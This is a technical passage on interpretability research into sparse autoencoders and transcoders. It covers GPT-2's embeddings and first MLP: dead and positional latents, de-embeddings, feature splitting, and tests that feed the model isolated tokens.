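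L0 is more direct evidence of combinations. If one latent encoded the token and one encoded the position, L0 would be 2, but on average 12.24 latents are active. (Bloom's summary gives about 5 for the first layer, which doesn't match his table.) Even if several of the active latents encode the position, several more are left for the token.

Such combinations could draw on latents like number 2575 of this dictionary, which has the automatically written label "instances of the word 'one'" on Neuronpedia. It fires on 0.016 percent of tokens. The word "one" is much more common than that in English, so the latent probably covers only one of GPT-2's tokens for it, most likely the version without a leading space, which would make the label too broad.

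Neuronpedia also multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and lists the vocabulary entries with the highest scores:

| Token | one | ones | ONE | oned | two | once | three | nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.18 | 2.83 | 2.24 | 1.61 | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.46 | 1.45 |

In later layers, a list like this suggests which next tokens a latent makes more likely. At the embedding site, the scores mainly show which embedding rows overlap with the decoder direction, because GPT-2 uses the same table for its embedding and unembedding. "Two", "three" and "nine" score about a third as high as "one", so the rows for number words seem to have something in common. A dictionary with too few latents can use such overlaps to rebuild a rare token from parts of more common ones.

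Another latent in the dictionary fires on arrows such as "->". Token latents also occur deeper in the model. Bloom shows one from layer 2 that fires on "c" when the tokenizer has split a word beginning with that letter.

### Why a fifth of the latents are dead

About 4,900 latents at the embedding site are dead. In the 2022 experiments with planted features, dead latents were a sign that the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. Here the tokens alone outnumber the latents two to one, so dead latents do not mean that a dictionary has found every feature.

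A programming error was part of the problem. A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the ordinary training loss, so training can't revive it. Bloom tried to revive such latents with ghost gradients, a technique that Anthropic had recently published. A latent that hasn't fired for 5,000 training steps gets an extra loss term, which trains it to predict whatever the rest of the dictionary fails to reconstruct. For this term, the latent's activation is $\exp(z)$ instead of $\text{ReLU}(z)$, where $z$ is the encoder's output before the ReLU. The exponential has a nonzero slope everywhere, so the encoder gets a gradient even when $z$ is negative.

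Bloom's code calculated $\exp(\text{ReLU}(z))$ instead. When $z$ is negative, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is 0 and the result is always 1, so the encoder direction of a dead latent got no gradient and the latent stayed dead. After a reader pointed out the error, Bloom found that a correct version leaves fewer dead latents. He had credited ghost gradients with the low number of dead latents in his later layers, but now attributed it to having made the dictionaries smaller.

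The error can't be the whole explanation, since the same code produced dictionaries with no dead latents for layers 6 to 11. Georg Lang suggested to Bloom that the sparsity penalty may have been effectively stronger in the early layers. GPT-2's embeddings are about ten times shorter than its later activations, and Bloom used the same L1 coefficient for every layer. The squared error grows with the square of an activation's length, while the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it, so the penalty weighs more when activations are short. This argument assumes that the code used the plain squared error, but readers of the code reported that it divided the error by a measure of the activations' size.

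Some of the 4,900 latents may also just fire rarely. The researcher who re-evaluated layers 1 and 7 used only 8,192 tokens to check for dead latents and found fewer live ones than Bloom had. In a sample that small, even the latent for "one" would fire only 1.3 times on average and would have about a 27 percent chance of never firing.

A full pass through the vocabulary can settle whether a latent is dead or rare. Let $e_i$ be the encoder direction of latent $i$ and let $b_i$ include all its constant terms. For token $v$ at position $t$, its input to the ReLU is

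$$z_i(v,t) = e_i \cdot W_E[v] + e_i \cdot W_{pos}[t] + b_i$$

Because the token and the position contribute separately, the largest possible value is

$$\max_{v,t} z_i(v,t) = \max_v \big(e_i \cdot W_E[v]\big) + \max_t \big(e_i \cdot W_{pos}[t]\big) + b_i$$

If this is zero or less, no token at any position can activate the latent, so it is truly dead. If it is positive, the latent can fire, and the calculation also shows which token activates it most. This check takes only 50,385 products per latent instead of 6.4 million. Nobody seems to have published the results of this check for Bloom's dictionary, so it is unclear how many of its apparently dead latents would fire on a rare token.

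### Separating tokens from positions

In the summer of 2024, Bilal Chughtai and Yeu-Tong Lau passed all 6.4 million embeddings through Bloom's layer-0 dictionary. It was an informal project that took a few days. They expected each latent to depend on either the token or the position, but not on both. Written as an equation, the activation of latent $i$ should be

$$f_i(v,t) = g_i(v) + h_i(t)$$

where for every latent either $g_i$ or $h_i$ is zero throughout. To test this, they held the token fixed and varied the position, and then did the reverse.

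The formula for $z_i$ shows why the result was not guaranteed. The token and the position always contribute separately before the ReLU. But if the bias is so negative that neither contribution can overcome it alone, the latent fires only for certain tokens at certain positions, and so represents a combination, like the latents of the *Paired* dictionary for "cat" and "dog".

A latent that depends only on position needs an encoder direction that has nearly the same dot product with all 50,257 token rows. The dot products can't all be equal, because the differences between the rows almost certainly span all 768 dimensions, so the token will have some influence. A token latent, however, can ignore position completely, because the differences between the 128 position rows span at most 127 dimensions.

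To find the positional latents, Chughtai and Lau calculated a score for each latent. They averaged its activation at each position over the whole vocabulary and took the highest of the 128 averages:

$$p_i = \max_t \; \frac{1}{50{,}257}\sum_v f_i(v,t)$$

A latent that fires on a single token gets a score close to zero, because its activation is divided by the size of the vocabulary. A latent that fires on every token at some position keeps its full activation as its score. A latent for a very broad class of tokens, such as all those with a leading space, could also score highly. Chughtai and Lau therefore plotted the high-scoring latents and found that their activations varied greatly with position and little with the token.

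The scores dropped quickly, and about 50 latents, or 0.2 percent of the dictionary, were positional. Token and positional latents were almost entirely separate. The autoencoder thus found the division between token and position that GPT-2's design guarantees, although its training loss has no term for either.

The dictionary's limited size may have helped it separate tokens from positions. It had fewer than 25,000 latents for 6.4 million token-position combinations, which left little room for latents that respond to a token at a particular position. A much wider dictionary might have more of these latents, since combining token and position in one latent lowers the sparsity penalty. The test also doesn't show whether the token latents correspond to individual tokens, because a latent that fires on 500 surnames at every position would pass it.

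### Positions in ranges

The first few positions each have at least one latent of their own, and some have several. Later positions share latents, each covering a range of neighbouring positions. Together, the roughly 50 latents cover all 128 positions.

Positions most likely share latents because neighbouring position rows point in almost the same direction. As with similar token rows, one latent halfway between two of them can represent both. For rows of length one with a cosine of 0.99, it leaves a squared error of only 0.005 on each, so a second latent would reduce the error very little. The earliest rows are further apart, which is consistent with their having separate latents. Rarity can't explain the sharing, because each position accounts for one token in 128, about as common as the eleventh most common token would be under Zipf's law. The dictionary hadn't run out of latents either,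 although the faulty ghost gradients may have kept it from reviving the dead ones.

Whether such a range counts as a recovered feature depends on what we take the true features to be. GPT-2's position embedding matrix has a row for position 50 but none for "positions 40 to 60". If each row is a feature, a latent for this range has poor precision for every position in it. If the feature is a smooth curve through the rows, each latent covers a piece of that curve, and the boundaries between pieces need not correspond to any distinction in GPT-2's computation.

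The shape of the activations is evidence for the curve. Each positional latent's pre-ReLU input is close to a sine wave across positions, but only one peak in the 128 positions rises above zero. A circle would produce the same pattern. If position corresponds to an angle $\theta$ on the circle and the encoder points at angle $\theta_i$, their dot product is $\cos(\theta - \theta_i)$. Subtracting a constant leaves only the top of the wave above zero. The width of the range where the latent is active then depends on the constant that the autoencoder learned, and GPT-2's position table need not contain boundaries between ranges.

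In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders on such a circle, with 4, 8 and 24 latents. Each latent covered part of the circle, and adding latents reduced the total loss slightly. Finer divisions allow a lower L1 penalty, but the gains shrink. Four directions at right angles can reconstruct any point on a circle of radius one exactly, at an average penalty of 1.27. The lowest possible average is 1.05 with eight evenly spaced directions and 1.006 with 24. A real encoder can only approximate these values.

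Chughtai and Lau expected the number of positional latents to change predictably with dictionary width, and suggested position embeddings as a simple setting for studying feature splitting. A wider dictionary should keep the same position ranges if they are real units, but split them into smaller ranges if they are pieces of a curve, until each of the 128 positions has its own latent. Nobody appears to have run this test on GPT-2's embeddings.

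In other settings, this kind of splitting could use up much of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues modelled an autoencoder that divides its latents between common curves and rare separate features. In one simulation with a single very common curve, 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to the curve. They do not know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When the points on their artificial curves also varied in length, the autoencoders stopped splitting the curves early.

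The damage should be small at GPT-2's embedding site in any case. The position curve is present in every activation, but it has only 128 points in Bloom's training data, so even a latent for each point would take up only 0.5 percent of the dictionary. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of 844 *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, found that the geometry of a layer's activations predicts how quickly reconstruction improves with dictionary width. In its experiments on artificial surfaces, the speed of improvement depended on the number of dimensions, while curvature determined the error that remained at the largest width. The position curve has only one dimension, which is another reason to expect a modest number of latents to cover most of it.

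### What happens after position 128

GPT-2 can handle 1,024 positions, but Bloom's training data contained only the first 128. When Chughtai and Lau tested later positions, the positional latents fired in the wrong places, so the dictionary encoded late positions as much earlier ones. Token latents became unreliable too. For example, the arrow latent also fired on "leep" late in a text. The reconstruction error grew larger than that of a random vector of similar length.

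An unfamiliar position can disturb a token latent because, in the formula for $z_i$, the new position row adds $e_i \cdot W_{pos}[t]$ to the input of every latent, and nothing in training kept this value small for positions after 128. Some latents cross their thresholds and add the directions of tokens that are not there. The dictionary also has no latents for the new position rows. A token latent can therefore have perfect precision on all 6.4 million embeddings and still fail on a longer text.

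Others had already found this failure. The researcher who re-evaluated Bloom's dictionaries for layers 1 and 7 at first found much higher losses than Bloom had reported. Logan Riggs traced the difference to text length, and the results matched when texts were limited to 128 tokens. A dictionary for Pythia-70M, a small model that uses rotary embeddings, did not fail on longer texts. But its training data also differed in that it included texts of varying lengths up to 128 tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the position encoding.

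At the embedding site, position is the only part of the input that changes after token 128, so it must cause the failure. This explanation is less certain in later layers. One researcher doubted that position accounts for most of the error there, because the position embedding is only a small part of activations with much larger norms.

### Positional latents in other layers and models

No one seems to have published a replication of the full pass through GPT-2's embeddings, so the count of about 50 positional latents still comes from one dictionary. Other studies have found positional latents in dictionaries for later layers and different kinds of models.

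*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025), an informal study of GPT-2 small, examined how the average activation of all latents changes with position. In TopK dictionaries, the average rose and fell about twice over 1,024 positions in most layers, and about four times in layers 1 to 3. Setting the position embeddings to zero or shuffling them removed the pattern. This suggests that the position embeddings cause it, but an average over all latents can't show whether particular latents encode position. The study calls the connection with positional latents speculative.

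Gao and colleagues found a different arrangement in layer 8 of the same model. The two latents that fired most often in their dictionaries tracked position. One fired more strongly later in the text and was active on about 40 percent of tokens, while the other fired more strongly earlier and was active on about 35 percent. A further latent had a large, nearly constant activation at the first position and smaller values elsewhere, which they attributed to interference. A dictionary can therefore represent position through the strength of a latent's activation, without dividing position into ranges.

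Vision transformers offer the closest comparison with GPT-2's embeddings. They divide an image into patches and treat each patch like a token. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries of 3,840 latents on four such models, each of which adds a learned position vector to every patch. Each image was a 14-by-14 grid of patches, giving 196 positions. In each model, 18 to 24 latents responded strongly to particular rows or columns. In the model they studied most closely, nearly all of these latents covered one or two neighbouring rows or columns each, and together they covered the image. This setting is less clean than GPT-2's embedding site because the dictionaries described the stream after two blocks, where attention and MLPs had already acted.

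Mannes and colleagues also tested whether these latents mattered, which Chughtai and Lau had not done:

- In the main model, a simple classifier could read a patch's exact position from the dictionary's reconstruction 99.7 percent of the time. After the researchers set the 20 positional latents to zero, it succeeded only 22.9 percent of the time. Removing 20 random latents had almost no effect.
- Swapping the positional latents' activations between patches of the same image lowered the accuracy of image classification by 24 to 31 percentage points more than swapping them between the same patch of two images did.
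- When the researchers zeroed the latents but added back the part of the activation that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct, the classifier recovered the exact position 57 to 93 percent of the time.

The model clearly used what these latents encoded, but the dictionary's reconstruction missed much of the information about position. The same could be true of GPT-2's embeddings, where unexplained variance of less than 1 percent might still be enough to distinguish neighbouring positions.

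A dictionary for a model of 3D shapes also produced latents that fire in stripes along one axis. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, concluded that the model itself represents position in separate states. Stripes alone do not show this, because an autoencoder would also produce them by dividing up a continuous coordinate. But when Miao and colleagues gradually removed a latent's contribution, the model's error changed slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Parts of the shape disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding along the axis. GPT-2's embedding table contains no such states for ranges of positions, but its later layers could treat neighbouring positions as a group. Measuring GPT-2's output while gradually removing a positional latent could test this.

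Models with rotary embeddings can have positional latents only after the first attention sublayer. Mannes and colleagues found no comparable row or column latents in vision transformers with rotary embeddings, but their dictionaries were also less reliable on those models. In the main rotary model, replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstruction changed the measured spatial structure considerably, even before they removed any latent.

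Rotary language models have directions that track position. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied *Gemma Scope* latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. They projected the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B onto each latent's decoder direction and compared the result with the distance from the start of the text, the last line break and the last full stop. Some directions had a rank correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative, with one of these distances. Directions that tracked sentences and paragraphs were most common before layer 10, while those that tracked the start of the text occurred throughout the model. Adding artificial line breaks did not reset the paragraph directions, which therefore seem to follow real paragraph breaks. Because Sun and colleagues measured projections instead of activations, their results show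 that the dictionary contains position-related directions, but not that the latents fire at the right places.

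## Dictionaries of the first MLP, checked against the model's weights

A researcher can test every possible input to GPT-2's embedding site. The first MLP has far too many inputs for this, because attention has already mixed in earlier tokens, which can be almost any text. But a transcoder for that MLP has encoder directions in the same 768-dimensional space as the token embeddings. The dot product of a latent's encoder direction with each token embedding predicts, from the weights alone, which tokens should make the latent fire.

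### Reading a latent off the embedding matrix

Dunefsky and colleagues call the result of this multiplication a de-embedding. One latent from their transcoder for GPT-2 small's first MLP shows how to calculate and use it:

1. Take the latent's encoder direction $e$, a list of 768 numbers.
2. Calculate its dot product with the embedding row of every token $v$ in the vocabulary, $s(v) = e \cdot W_E[v]$. This gives 50,257 scores.
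3. Sort the scores. For this latent, the highest belong to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".
4. Look for a pattern. These are all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish, so the latent should fire on such names.
5. Run the model on ordinary text and see whether it does.

The first four steps use no text, so the fifth is an independent test. Researchers who only browse the texts on which a latent fires most strongly draw their explanation from the same examples that then seem to confirm it.

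A high score doesn't guarantee that the latent fires. Leaving aside layer normalisation, the input to its ReLU for token $v$ at position $t$ is

$$z = e \cdot W_E[v] + e \cdot W_{pos}[t] + \sum_h e \cdot \text{attn}_h + b$$

and the de-embedding covers only the first term. Suppose that " Obama" contributes 3, a head that looks back at " Barack" contributes 2, and the bias is −4. Without " Barack", the sum is −1 and the latent stays silent. With it, the sum is 1 and the latent fires. This is an input-bigram latent, but " Obama" would be at the top of its de-embedding and we would probably take it for a token latent.

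The weights can reveal the previous token too. If a head puts weight $a$ on an earlier position $s$, it contributes

$$a\,\big((W_O W_V)^T e\big) \cdot x_s$$

The weight $a$ depends on the text, but the vector $(W_O W_V)^T e$ does not. The dot products of this vector with the embedding rows give a second list of tokens, those that raise the latent through this head when they appear earlier in the text. In the example, " Barack" would be at the top. This second list is unnecessary for the Pythia models because their first MLP does not receive attention output.

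Layer normalisation makes the ranking less exact. It divides each vector by a measure of its size, so the raw scores overstate the effect of tokens with long embedding rows.

### Fixed connections and a blind test

De-embeddings are a special case of a more general property of transcoders. Suppose that latent $i$ in an early transcoder has decoder direction $d_i$, and that latent $j$ in a later transcoder has encoder direction $e_j$. At the same token, the early latent's direct contribution to the later one is

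$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \;\times\; \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the early latent's activation. The second factor is one number for the whole model, and a researcher can calculate it without running any text. SAEs placed before and after an MLP don't allow this, because the MLP's non-linear function lies between them and the strength of the connection changes with every input. A de-embedding is the case in which a token embedding takes the place of the early latent.

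To find out whether such readings are reliable, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to explain latents in GPT-2's ninth MLP without seeing any text. They could see which latents fired at which position, but not the tokens. For one input that strongly activated latent 355, they traced the activation back to several latents of the first MLP and read their de-embeddings:

| Position | Top tokens in the de-embedding |
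|---|---|
| 37 (where latent 355 fired) | variants of the semicolon, for two latents |
| 36 | years such as 1973, 1971 and 1967 |
| 31 | an opening bracket |

At position 35, a latent in the seventh MLP had strong fixed connections to two more first-MLP latents, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames such as Burnett and Hawkins. The researchers guessed that latent 355 fires on semicolons inside citations, and the hidden text turned out to contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

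Misleading de-embeddings would probably have led to a wrong guess, so this supports the method, although it tests only a few latents. The first MLP's latents also don't match tokens one to one, since two latents shared the semicolon and one covered several different years.

Dunefsky and colleagues report that latents of the first MLP tend to respond to single tokens, but they give no count. In six of their case studies, where they kept the text hidden from themselves, they also did not look at which of these latents were active, because that would have revealed much of the text.

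They also studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They ran all 100 versions of the prompt and picked the latents of the eleventh MLP whose activations varied most. They then looked for the first-MLP latents with the strongest fixed connections to these through one attention head. The first-MLP latents they found had two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens. This is unlikely to be chance, because two-digit numbers make up only 0.2 percent of the vocabulary and the researchers selected the latents by connection strength, not by their de-embeddings.

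### The one-layer model of 2023

The best-known dictionaries of a first MLP are older and don't allow this check. Bricken and colleagues trained them on the 512 neurons inside the only MLP of a one-layer transformer, so the encoder directions are combinations of neurons and can't be multiplied directly by token embeddings. For a few latents, the researchers instead wrote independent rules for when the latent should fire.

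One latent in their dictionary of 4,096 responded to Arabic script. Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, so a program can score each token $s$ by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in the data as a whole:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share was 25 percent when the latent was barely active and 98 percent when its activation was above 5. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the rule.

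The latent's recall was weaker than its precision. In a random sample, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic latent fired on exactly those five. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the latent fired only on the second, while a different latent fired on the first. These gaps resemble what was later called feature absorption.

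A latent for DNA sequences had a correlation of 0.8 with its rule, which matched strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The rule was less sensitive than the latent because it missed sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases. A mismatch can therefore come from a flaw in the rule. Bricken and colleagues chose these latents because their rules were easy to write, so we can't infer from these results how well a typical latent would do.

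The model's weights did provide a check on the output side. Because the model has only one layer, a latent affects the next-token scores almost linearly. Multiplying its decoder direction by the MLP's output weights and the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it makes more likely. For the Arabic latent, these were mostly pieces of Arabic characters. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a matching latent. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but their output scores had a correlation of only 0.23. The Arabic tokens had high scores in both models, while the scores of the other tokens were largely unrelated.

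Bricken and colleagues attribute the unrelated scores to interference, in which overlapping feature directions give each latent small, meaningless weights for many tokens. Embedding rows also overlap, so the highest-scoring tokens in a de-embedding are probably informative and the rest mostly noise.

### Single-token latents that split by context

In their smaller dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents that fired strongly on one token, apparently on every occurrence, and on nothing else. They discuss these among features that looked like bugs. The direct path from the embedding to the output can already learn which tokens usually follow a given token, so using MLP neurons for the same statistics would be redundant.

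Their explanation is feature splitting. They think the MLP has no feature for " P", the first token of a word such as " Pattern", but many features for " P" in different contexts. A small dictionary has to merge these into one latent, and a larger dictionary can separate them. They found many " P" latents with different contexts in the larger dictionaries, and identified them by hand rather than by cosine similarity. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the".

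An alternative explanation is that the larger dictionary cuts one real feature into pieces because this lowers its training loss, as in the toy examples of earlier sections. The latents' effects on the output help to decide between the two. In the dictionary of 512 latents, one fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "remainder". In the dictionary of 16,384, different latents take over different subjects:

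| Subject in which the latent fires on "the" | Words it makes more likely |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian |

The autoencoder's training did not use the model's output weights, so there would be no reason to expect such fitting words from an arbitrary division. For these latents, at least, the split seems to follow a distinction that the model makes. The splits did not form a neat tree, however, because latents in a smaller dictionary could both divide and merge with others in a larger one.

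A dictionary that is too small therefore seems to have a different effect here than at the embedding site, where it has to merge similar tokens. In the MLP of the one-layer model, it merged different contexts of the same token. So even a single-token latent with perfect precision and recall may reflect a dictionary with too few latents rather than a recovered feature.

The number of latents for a given context also depends on the dictionary's size. For text in base64, which encodes computer data as letters and digits, the dictionary of 512 had one latent and the dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third fired more on base64 strings that decode to readable text, though at first it seemed to the researchers to fire at random.

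### Numbers with the same last digit

Many tokens share some of the structure in the first MLP's output, and a search for token latents would miss it. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that map a token to the next one in a sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2". They focused on one head in the thirteenth block of Pythia-1.4B, which can do this from the first MLP's output. In Pythia this output depends only on the current token, so they could calculate it for each token without using any text.

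They trained an SAE with 512 latents on the outputs for the numbers 0 to 500, with and without a leading space, and for a smaller set of other ordered tokens such as months, days and number words. Then, for each number up to 99, they looked for the latent whose removal most reduced the probability that the head gave to the next number. Numbers with the same last digit often had the same most important latent. For example, one latent could be the most important for 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93. On average, a single latent was the most important one for 58.5 percent of the numbers that shared a last digit.

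The autoencoder had only about half as many latents as there were number tokens, so some sharing was to be expected. The size of the dictionary doesn't explain why numbers shared latents by last digit and not, say, with their neighbours. Gould and colleagues also found the pattern without an SAE:

- They trained a linear classifier to read the last digit from the MLP's output. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.71 with those of the SAE. It also gave the right value for 94 of 102 number words, months, Roman numerals and other tokens that it had not seen in training.
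- They switched off single neurons of the first MLP and measured the effect on counting. Among the 16 most important neurons, the most common firing pattern repeated every ten numbers.
- They subtracted the latent direction for 5 from the MLP's output for "fifth" and added the one for 7. The head then gave "eighth" the highest score among the ordinal words.

When the new digit was larger than the old one, the last method worked in 89 percent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 but in only 53 percent for months, and it failed for days and letters. The ten latents also do not explain why the head favours later items in a sequence over earlier ones.

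The latents for last digits score poorly against an answer key that lists only tokens. A latent that fires on 3, 13 and 23 has low precision for each of them, even though the model uses what it represents. Gould and colleagues selected latents by their effect on counting, so the same dictionary could also contain latents for individual numbers.

A larger dictionary might lose the shared latents. If the output for each number were the sum of a direction for its tens and one for its last digit, a separate latent for every number would lower the L1 penalty, as latents for complete embeddings did in the "cat" and "dog" example. The training loss therefore favours single-token latents once the dictionary has room for them, even where the model itself uses shared directions.

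### What an SAE and a transcoder are rewarded for

An SAE has to reconstruct the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder needs to keep only what affects the MLP's output. If the first MLP gives the same output for "color" and "colour", a transcoder can use one latent that fires on both, with no loss of accuracy. The two tokens' embedding rows still differ, so an SAE trained on the MLP's input can lower its reconstruction error by distinguishing them.

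Context can instead lead a transcoder to learn latents that an SAE on the MLP's input doesn't need. If the MLP treats " Obama" differently after " Barack", a latent for the pair can help the transcoder predict the MLP's output. The SAE may need only one latent for each token, because the input is still a sum of the two tokens' contributions.

The first MLP seems to preserve most token identities. Gould and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the token from the first MLP's output in Pythia-1.4B, and it correctly identified 97.4 percent of 1,000 held-out tokens. A transcoder that predicts this output accurately must therefore also distinguish nearly all tokens, so many single-token latents would not be surprising.

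Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder with an SAE by inspecting 50 random latents from each, without knowing which latents came from which. Both took the same input as the MLP.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, and fires on a single token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |

The last row fits the idea that an SAE is more likely to store the token itself. The split of the 22 context-free latents is about 2.4 standard deviations from even, which would be unusual but not extraordinary if they had been divided at random.

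These latents come from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and the comparison doesn't carry over to a first layer. At Pythia's first MLP, the last row would be meaningless because no latent there could respond to context. A useful comparison would need an SAE and a transcoder of the same size and L0, trained on a model such as GPT-2, where attention comes before the first MLP.

### Latents that copy neurons

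A transcoder's latents can also be checked against the MLP's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did this for 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers:

$$a_i = \sigma(W_{gate}^{(i)} x)\,(W_{up}^{(i)} x)$$

When such a neuron is strongly active, it responds roughly to a single input direction, which is $W_{up}^{(i)} + W_{gate}^{(i)}$ when the activation is positive and $W_{up}^{(i)} - W_{gate}^{(i)}$ when it is negative. Every neuron also has an output direction, so a latent's encoder direction can be compared with the neuron's input direction and its decoder direction with the neuron's output direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a latent as neuron-aligned if both cosines with the same neuron are above 0.7 (0.6 in some analyses). In Gemma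 3 4B, the best match for a random encoder direction would have a cosine of only about 0.08.

The next table gives the average percentage of neuron-aligned latents in the two halves of several models, first among all latents and then among the active ones:

| Transcoder | All latents, first half | All latents, second half | Active latents, first half | Active latents, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
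| Gemma 3 4B, low L0 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 4B, high L0 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 41 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.5 | 10.7 | 12 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9 | 17.7 | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6.5 | 9.4 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 8.4 | 7.2 | 10 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer | 23.9 | 21.7 | 43 | 35 |

In most of these models, active latents match neurons more often in the second half of the layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the share that match is near zero in the early layers and passes 50 percent around the middle. But the two Gemma 3 4B transcoders differ a great deal in the first half, so the share depends on the training settings as well as the model.

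The last two rows are cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the stream at one layer and can add to the outputs of later MLPs as well as that layer's own. A token latent in the first layer could therefore supply what several later MLPs compute from that token. This would be a compact description, but the model may not work that way. In both transcoders, latents that relied more on their connections to later layers matched neurons less well, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the model's own computation.

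### What low neuron alignment means in early layers

Shabalin and Piotrowski are sceptical of latents that match no neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they compared how small changes in the input affect the output of the MLP and of the transcoder. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron-aligned latents alone also scored about 0.3, while all the others together scored 0.05. The researchers also trained TopK transcoders with about a million latents from two random starts. About 22,000 latents appeared in both, and about half of these matched a neuron. Of the 11,500 neuron-aligned latents, 10,500 reappeared.

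JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. In one with 262,144 latents, about 67,000 reappeared after retraining from another random start, but only 13,000 matched a neuron. Many latents can therefore be reproducible without matching a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these.

Low alignment is also expected in a first layer because tokens far outnumber neurons. GPT-2's first MLP has 3,072 neurons for 50,257 tokens, so at most one token in sixteen could have its own neuron. If a transcoder had a latent for each common token, most of its latents would match no neuron.

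An experiment with word pairs shows that early latents can represent something that single neurons do not. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security", and looked for the single latent or neuron that best recognised each one. Half of the negative examples had the second word without the first, and half had the first word followed by something else. They measured recognition by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A latent that fired whenever the second word appeared would reach 0.75, because it could rule out only the half of the negatives without that word.

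In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single latents averaged 0.988 and the best single neurons 0.891. Both are well above 0.75, so information about the previous word has reached the first MLP. Using eight neurons per phrase raised the average to 0.991, so the neurons hold the information jointly.

The researchers then took the best latent for each phrase from the first six layers and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 percent of the phrases, compared with none for neurons. For Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder reached 21.7 percent and an ordinary TopK transcoder 2.6 percent, although their AUCs were similar. Whether a dictionary has a dedicated latent for an input bigram thus depends heavily on how it was trained, even when the model's activations contain the bigram.

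The training method also affects the encoder directions, on which de-embeddings depend. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a layer-22 transcoder from the neurons' directions instead of random ones, the share of latents whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. If encoder directions in first-layer transcoders also depend on the starting point, two transcoders could predict the MLP's output equally well and still give different de-embeddings. Training several on GPT-2's first MLP from different starting points and comparing their token lists would show how far a single list can be trusted.

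## Tests with isolated tokens and token pairs

Another way to find token latents is to give the model one token with no other text and record which latents fire. If a latent responds to " Obama" in any sentence, it should also respond when " Obama" stands alone. Testing GPT-2's whole vocabulary takes only 50,257 one-token inputs. The method also works in deeper layers, where researchers can't list every input or compare encoder directions with token embeddings.

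In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) applied this test to Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small. They estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 percent reconstruct common bigrams. Their dictionary measurements come from layers 5 to 11, not the first layer, and the most detailed come from layer 8.

At layer 8, 76 percent of the latents fired on at least one isolated token. This criterion is loose, because a latent can respond to a token in isolation and to something else in ordinary text. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore checked whether the isolated tokens predicted which tokens would activate the latent in longer texts. The strongest isolated token matched for 39 percent of these latents, and at least one token matched for 66 percent, or about 30 and 50 percent of the whole dictionary.

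They also labelled the first 21 latents of the layer-8 dictionary by hand. Nine responded to a single token, such as "Pier" or "told", and four to a group of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Three responded to groups of bigrams, such as the "s" after a number in "20s". The other five were mixed, depended on more distant text or had no clear meaning.

### Why the test needs a start token

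These tests feed the model a start token followed by the token of interest, and the researchers record the activations at the second position. Many language models store very large values at the first position that hardly depend on the token there, and attention heads in later layers often attend to that position when they have nothing else to copy. A token fed in alone would occupy the first position, so its activations would carry little information about it. A longer online version of the study, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, keeps the start token for this reason. In GPT-2, putting even a random word in front works much better than putting nothing there, while Gemma models do best with their own start token.

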